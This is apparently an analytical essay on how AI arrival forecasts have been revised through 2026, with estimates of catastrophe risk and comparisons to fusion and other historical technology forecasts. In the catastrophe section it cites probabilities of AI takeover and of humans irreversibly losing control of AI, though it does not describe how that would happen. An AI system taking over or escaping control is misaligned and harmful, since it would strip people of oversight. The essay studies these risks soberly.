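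| April to August 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 → November 2027 | A few weeks later | Staff surveys and company revenue | Two further methods |
| August to November 2026 | AI that replaces human researchers: even odds before 2029 → likely in 2027 | A few weeks later | METR's report on Anthropic | August model cut down to fit the report, several simple trends |

The first and last revisions both concern how much AI speeds up research. In December 2025 the team moved its dates later because it expected a smaller speed-up than *AI 2027* had assumed. In November 2026 it moved them earlier because the speed-up seemed to be larger. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the team calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level by early November. In a reconstruction of *AI 2027*, progress reaches that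 pace only in about April 2027. On this estimate, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February was five months ahead of it by November.

A reversal this sharp calls for some caution about the measurement. METR's central estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. As 凤凰网 points out, a published curve supports the 1.9. The 1.7 also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and outsiders can check much less of the evidence for that guess.

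The headline of that article says that a former OpenAI researcher has "changed his tune", much as the January headlines said he had delayed doomsday. The headline also omits the article's condition that nobody slows AI down. In both cases the press treated an ordinary revision of a forecast as if he had gone back on his word.

Others revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to it by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people had overreacted and now expected superintelligence in 2027.

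### Errors in one direction

Over ten years, forecast dates have mostly moved closer, which may mean that forecasters are slow to learn or that AI has repeatedly surprised them. Forecasts on questions with definite answers help distinguish these explanations. In Grace's December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' solution to one of these problems, with a computer-checked proof.

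Todd's record shows how a reasonable person could underestimate how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% by 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often lay about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Averaging two plausible trends is reasonable, but the result will look wrong whichever trend continues. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend, and his forecasts improved.

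Forecasts have erred in both directions. Todd suggests reading "six months" from company leaders as six to eighteen months. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. *AI 2027*, which looked extreme to many people in 2025, was among the more accurate forecasts. Even so, it underestimated revenue: it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

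Forecasters who underestimated AI's revenue and its progress in mathematics and programming mostly did so because they did not expect the faster trend to continue. Their errors share a cause, so they shouldn't count as dozens of separate failures. The record is good evidence that people underrated the recent pace of AI, but weaker evidence that today's forecast dates are still too late, because most forecasters have now included the faster pace in their figures.

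### Estimates of catastrophe

If the risk given arrival stays the same, earlier arrival dates should raise a catastrophe forecast a lot over short periods but only a little over long ones. For example, if the median arrival date moves from 2060, as seen from 2022, to 2047, as seen from 2023, and the hazard rate is constant in each case, the chance of arrival rises from 76% to 89% by 2100 and from 28% to 39% by 2040. With a 5% risk given arrival, the chance of catastrophe rises from 3.8% to 4.5% by 2100 and from 1.4% to 1.9% by 2040. The change in the 2100 forecast is too small to show up in a survey where people answer in round numbers.

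In Grace's surveys, respondents estimate the risk given arrival directly. They are told to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and then say how good or bad the long-run result will be. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question doesn't include an arrival date, so a steady answer is consistent with the thirteen-year shift in forecast dates. It suggests only that researchers didn't think an earlier arrival much more dangerous than a later one.

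Small differences in these answers mean little. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents gave a median of 10% to the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, which is perhaps the best-known single estimate. In a 2024 talk, he described changes since then, some of which lower the risk and some of which raise it. Leading systems now learned from human writing, which made them less alien than the game-playing agents he had in mind when writing the book, and governments had started to take the danger seriously. But companies had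 also begun to race one another. Most of this is evidence about how great the risk would be if transformative AI arrived, and has nothing to do with how many years had passed.

The largest study of such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to change one another's minds and mostly failed. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. No published revision over time is nearly as large as that spread.

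In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how worried they were about the long run. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

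The specialists' forecasts made that result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now give the specialists a weight of 79% on questions about the speed of AI progress. Applying the same weight to extinction would raise their blended estimate from 1.7% to 2.4%. This treats a mathematics contest as evidence about extinction, which is justified only to the extent that the superforecasters' low extinction figure came from expecting slow progress. If it came from confidence that people would keep control of powerful AI, the contest result gives no reason to change the estimate.

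Short-term estimates have moved as the formula implies. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, and the chance that AI could build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all of a star's energy output) by 2030 at 15%. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. His yearly chance of arrival had therefore risen from the roughly 2% implied by his 2023 forecast to about 33%, though the thresholds are not identical. His November figures imply a risk of 30% or somewhat more if superintelligence arrives, which is not far above the old 22%, so nearly all the increase in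 his concern about the coming year comes from expecting superintelligence sooner.

In November, METR also judged the risk of catastrophe separately from how much AI was speeding up research. According to 凤凰网, METR and Anthropic both thought it unlikely that Anthropic's mid-July models would directly cause a catastrophe when used to automate research. But METR thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its work, and that the speed-up might already have reached Anthropic's own warning threshold.

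Few published forecasts let readers separate the two parts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a partial exception, because it includes some forecasts made both with and without the assumption of rapid AI progress. For example, experts give about a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among those economies to stay about the same. If AI progresses faster than expected, a reader can put more weight on the 25% figure without asking the experts again.

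Researchers have also become more willing to act on the danger, or at least to say they would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which a person could hold whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

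### Rules announced in advance

Forecasters who set a rule in advance for how the coming year's events will change their forecast can't later interpret those events to suit it. Kokotajlo comes closest to having such a rule. He writes a detailed account of how he expects AI to develop, later estimates how fast events are moving relative to it, and lengthens or shortens the remaining timeline to match. In August 2026 he put the pace at about 75% of that in *AI 2027*. That pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% would have implied early 2028. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it still requires judgement about which predictions to count and how to average them, as the argument over the 65% figure shows.

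The rule pushes the dates back when events lag behind the scenario, but it never lowers the forecaster's confidence in the scenario itself. If AI progress had stalled completely, the pace would have dropped towards zero and the predicted date would have moved back without limit, but the forecaster would still have expected the same scenario. The rule needs to be paired with a rival account whose probability can rise.

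Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 precisely enough for events to prove it right or wrong. It then works out what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely. The author, Greenblatt, credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had come with intermediate predictions. Intermediate milestones let readers revise the forecast before the deadline instead of having to wait for it to pass. A full rule for revising the forecast would also state the new probability after each milestone is passed or missed. Neither Greenblatt's milestones nor Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include these probabilities.

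Updating on a fixed schedule also shows more accurately how much forecasters change their minds. People are more likely to announce a revision when it is large, so occasional announcements exaggerate the changes. In April the AI Futures Project said that it tentatively planned to update every quarter, which would include quarters when its forecasts barely changed. It has kept to this only roughly. The second-quarter update came out in mid-August because other work had taken priority, and the November update came early because the team thought the news was urgent.

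The people who publish revisions are also unusual. Most of them study AI forecasting for a living, think the subject urgent and read one another's work. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to publish a new date every few months, and changes of mind among people who have never named a date go unrecorded. Surveys of researchers are less affected by this selection because the organisers choose whom to ask. The dates in those surveys also moved closer, which suggests that selection alone doesn't explain the general direction. It may still explain some of the size of the recent changes, since the revisions published in November 2026 come mostly from people who already expected AGI soon.

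Even a careful forecaster's published dates contain some noise. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April post first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at their numbers, but without new evidence, they said they were close to Lifland on both milestones, with a slightly earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for AI that matches top experts. They added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". A shift of a few months in anyone's median may reflect only this kind of instability.

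## How older technology forecasts fared as their dates passed

Detailed records of AI forecasts cover only about ten years, and the event they predict has not happened. Forecasts of older technologies have had more time to prove right or wrong. People once joked about the lateness of a technology that is now in everyday use, just as they still joke about fusion power, which has missed many forecast dates. A sceptic might expect AI to go the way of fusion, but it could also arrive late, as the other technology did.

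### Fusion power

Fusion, the reaction that heats the sun, would supply almost unlimited clean energy if engineers could run it cheaply on Earth. The joke is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion was, then fitted curves to the estimates. The last column of the table adds each predicted wait to the year of the estimate.

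| Year of the estimate | Years until fusion power reaches a grid | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

In the first decade the expected date moved 19 years later, close to the two years per year that Gott's formula implies. It moved between nine and ten years in the second decade, the only one that fits the joke, and not at all in the third.

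The record is thin, though. Only one statement about a first power plant predates 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away, so the figure for 1993 depends heavily on it. About a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke itself, which Takeda and colleagues count as forecasts because they think scientists who repeat it probably share the sentiment. They even count a 2011 book as forecasting a fifty-year wait, although it mentions the joke to dispel it. When they fitted straight lines instead of curves, the predicted wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for commercial power, but neither trend was statistically significant.

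The dates given in some individual forecasts have now arrived. A 2005 history of the American programme gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article put commercial fusion electricity "probably still 10 years away". No fusion plant supplies a grid yet. A more cautious forecast from 1989 could still prove right. In it, an American committee expected large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later.

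Many forecast dates for fusion also depended on funding. In 1976 the American government's energy research agency published a plan with different timelines for several levels of funding. At the highest level a demonstration plant would start up around 1990, and at the lowest it never would. Funding later fell below even the lowest level, so the failure to build a plant by 1990 is little evidence against the plan's engineering. One fusion researcher told Gizmodo that progress will come "in proportion to resources and funding". Lack of funding is a weaker excuse for someone who forecast a calendar date, because they also had to forecast whether the money would come. It is weaker still for AI forecasters at present, since investment in AI has grown faster than most of them expected.

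The physicist Peter Turchi, who has worked on fusion and related fields for sixty years, remembers a different pattern, in which the predicted wait for a reactor matched the age of the research programmes. People told him it was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, and twenty years away when they were twenty. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power’s future*, calls this a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time", which is almost exactly how Caves described the state of mind behind Gott's formula. Published estimates for commercial fusion fit the pattern for a while. They were 25 to 30 years in 1986, when the programmes were roughly 35 years old, and mostly about 50 years in the early 2000s, when the programmes were about 50. By 2022 the programmes were about seventy years old, but the estimates had dropped to between 8 and 28 years. Either fusion now has a time scale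 other than the elapsed time, or forecasters have become too hopeful again.

### Late arrivals

People once joked that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi thinks it succeeded because engineers could quickly build and test one version after another, which gave them a measure of progress other than the years gone by. Useful fusion experiments have mostly been too large and expensive for that. AI is much more like electric propulsion in this respect, since developers train and release new models every few months.

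Other inventions arrived after even their inventors had become pessimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Self-driving cars are harder to classify. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and that the team was committed to making sure this didn't happen. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Both dates had passed by October 2020, when Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Urmson's forecast was about a year late if that service counts as meeting it, but it remains unfulfilled if the test is whether teenagers still need licences. An argument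 from "the failure of self-driving cars" therefore depends on a threshold, which the person making it often doesn't state.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress through "grind", which takes work and money, from progress through "insight", which takes an unexpected idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. They took its age, then 153 years, as a hint that it probably wouldn't be solved soon, though they stressed how hard such things are to predict. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later, in November 2026. Gott's formula, applied in 2012, would have given an 8% chance of a proof within that time. The problem's age was a fair reason to expect a long wait, but it gave no information about the AI that would help to prove it.

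### Whether delay predicts more delay

If nobody knows a technology's yearly chance of arrival, each missed date is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. Testing whether overdue technologies are in fact less likely to arrive in a given year requires more evidence than a list of famous disappointments.

Suppose a hundred technologies miss their forecast dates, and each then has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, however late it is. After thirty years, about 79 will have arrived and 21 will not. People joke about the 21 and take the 79 for granted. Anyone who studies only the 21 will find that delay was followed by more delay in every case, even though the yearly chance of arrival never fell.

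A fair test would follow all hundred and measure what share of those still missing arrives in each decade. If every technology had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the share would be 40% in every decade. If half had a 10% yearly chance and half had a 1% chance, the share would be 37% in the first decade, 25% in the second and 17% in the third, because the easier technologies tend to arrive first and leave the group. A decline like this would confirm that the longer a technology has been delayed, the less likely it is to arrive in the next decade. But the effect would be limited, since a technology already twenty years late would still have about a one in six chance of arriving in the next ten.

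The published studies of old forecasts report success rates, not figures of this kind. Fusion fits the claim that the chance falls, while electric propulsion doesn't, but two cases that people remember because of a joke are too few and too selectively remembered to test it. The claim therefore still rests mainly on the theoretical argument about unknown rates.

### Old forecasts of AI

AI forecasts also have a long record of missed dates. Forecasters are commonly suspected of always putting AI about twenty years away, or of putting it just within their own lifetimes. The first habit would let them seem relevant without risking an embarrassing failure during their careers. The second, known as the Maes-Garreau law, would let them hope that AI might save them from death.

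Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 to test whether forecasters tend to place AI about 20 years ahead, and whether they tend to place it near the end of their own lives. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Among the 62 that they labelled as expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which they called weak evidence for the first pattern. They found little support for the second. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

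The paper became better known for a third, mistaken finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, including whether the prediction relied on "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and credited the open data for its discovery.

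Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. People working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The samples are small, but people who have staked their work or reputation on AGI seem the most likely to say it is about twenty years away.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, gives a better test of whether the predicted wait for AI stays constant. It excludes duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI, which leaves 65 predictions. The predicted wait hardly changed with the year of the prediction (the correlation was 0.13), but this is weak evidence of a constant wait because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than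 the overall median of 30 years, which had a 1.6% probability of happening by chance. The forecaster's age was unrelated to the predicted wait, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

The predicted distance to advanced AI has not stayed constant since then. In Grace's surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023.

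Those six early predictions have shaped the field's reputation for overconfidence, perhaps unfairly. A 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people, and its results suggest that most computer scientists of the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but few people cite their forecast. AI Impacts also compared later public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later on average. People who expect AI soon are more likely to announce their forecasts, so a critic who collects public statements will find more failed predictions than one who samples the field.

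### Scoring long lists of forecasts

Studies that score a whole list of forecasts avoid some of this selection, because someone else drew up the list before the results were in. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which called 100 technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half to be good and timely. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

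Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the 100 forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably meant these forecasts were nearly certain, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations and gave those odds of up to about five to one. They must therefore have thought the first hundred were more than 83% likely. About 45% of the hundred came true, so they were very overconfident.

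Military forecasts did much better in one study. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. The average was high partly because a weapon counted as having arrived if any country had built and qualified a working system, even if no army used it. The study also ignored technologies that arrived but that none of the five works had forecast, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation.

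Their lowest score, 0.50, was for weapons that hit targets in direct view. Four of the nine forecasts in that group form two contradictory pairs, and such a pair can't average much more than half the full score. One writer expected aircraft to carry powerful lasers while another expected no laser weapons on the ground or in the air. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns disagreed in a similar way.

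*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 forecasts from 16 reports, on subjects from population to space travel, and was able to check 435 of them. All looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the stated wait, so an event forecast for twenty years ahead had to happen after 14 to 26 years. About 35% succeeded overall, and 37% of the technology forecasts did. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

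Forecasts made more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as those made ten years ahead. But longer forecasts were allowed larger errors, nine years either side for a thirty-year forecast compared with three for a ten-year one, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. An earlier project by the same group, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used the same 30% rule, but according to Kott and Perconti its success rate fell from about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones.

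| Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations for 2000 | Judges rate it good and timely | About 45% |
| Military technologies for 2020 | A working, tested system exists by then | 0.76 on average |
| Technology, more than ten years ahead (2013 study) | Event within 30% of the stated wait | 14% |
| All subjects, at least ten years ahead (2018 study) | Event within 30% of the stated wait | 35% |

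Results from 14% to 76% reflect the choice of lists and tests at least as much as the skill of forecasters.

Both studies with the 30% rule also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This even split understates how often forecasters were too optimistic, because the size of an error can be measured only for events that have happened. Forecasts whose dates have passed without the event happening were also too early, but they are left out.

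*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so scepticism was not a safer alternative. Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of AI catastrophe need both kinds, and by this record the estimated risk of catastrophe once transformative AI arrives deserves even less confidence than the estimated arrival date.

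In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from such studies, including the one he commissioned from Mullins. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a success rate of 45% could mean perfect judgement or gross overconfidence. The studies usually lack a simple baseline method to show how hard the questions were, and few forecasters had reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser finds her model of such a guess unconvincing.

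### Using the record for AI

The most useful lesson is that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates. A forecast of transformative AI at the end of 2036 would count as correct in Mullins's study if it arrived between the end of 2033 and the end of 2039. If AI forecasts are about as accurate as the technology forecasts she studied, the chance of that is 37%, so a forecaster with no other evidence should put more than 60% of the probability outside those six years. The studies are too inconsistent to justify the exact figure, but even those that found higher accuracy give little support to a forecast that allows a range of only two or three years.

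There is some reason to expect AI forecasts to do better, because computing has been the easiest field to forecast in several of these studies. Among Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The military forecasts averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright attributes the success in computing to a trend that forecasters could extend, since computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Extending that trend helps forecast transformative AI only if the trend is enough to produce it. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many people predicted AI for the year when computers would match the brain without showing that no new insight was needed. Old forecasts can't show whether current methods suffice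 (account A) or AI needs new ideas (account B).

Forecasters' interests also distort the record. Three in four of the private fusion companies surveyed in 2022 expected to generate power in the 2030s, and they need investors to believe them because they have so much to build. The shorter predicted waits in the fusion literature date from the years when such companies multiplied. Takeda, who is also chief strategist of a fusion startup according to Gizmodo, thinks that the companies have both contributed to the progress and benefited from it. AI companies have the same incentive to name early dates. But money raised on an optimistic forecast can help it come true, just as a lack of money can prevent that, as happened with the fusion plan of 1976. A forecaster should therefore give such dates less weight without ignoring them.

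Fusion's delays are about equally likely whether or not current methods are enough to build transformative AI, so they give no reason to shift probability between views of AI as the years pass. They can only inform the starting probabilities, as one example of how long an ambitious technology may take. A sceptic who took fusion's delays into account in 2026 and cites them again in 2031 as a further reason to expect delay has counted them twice.
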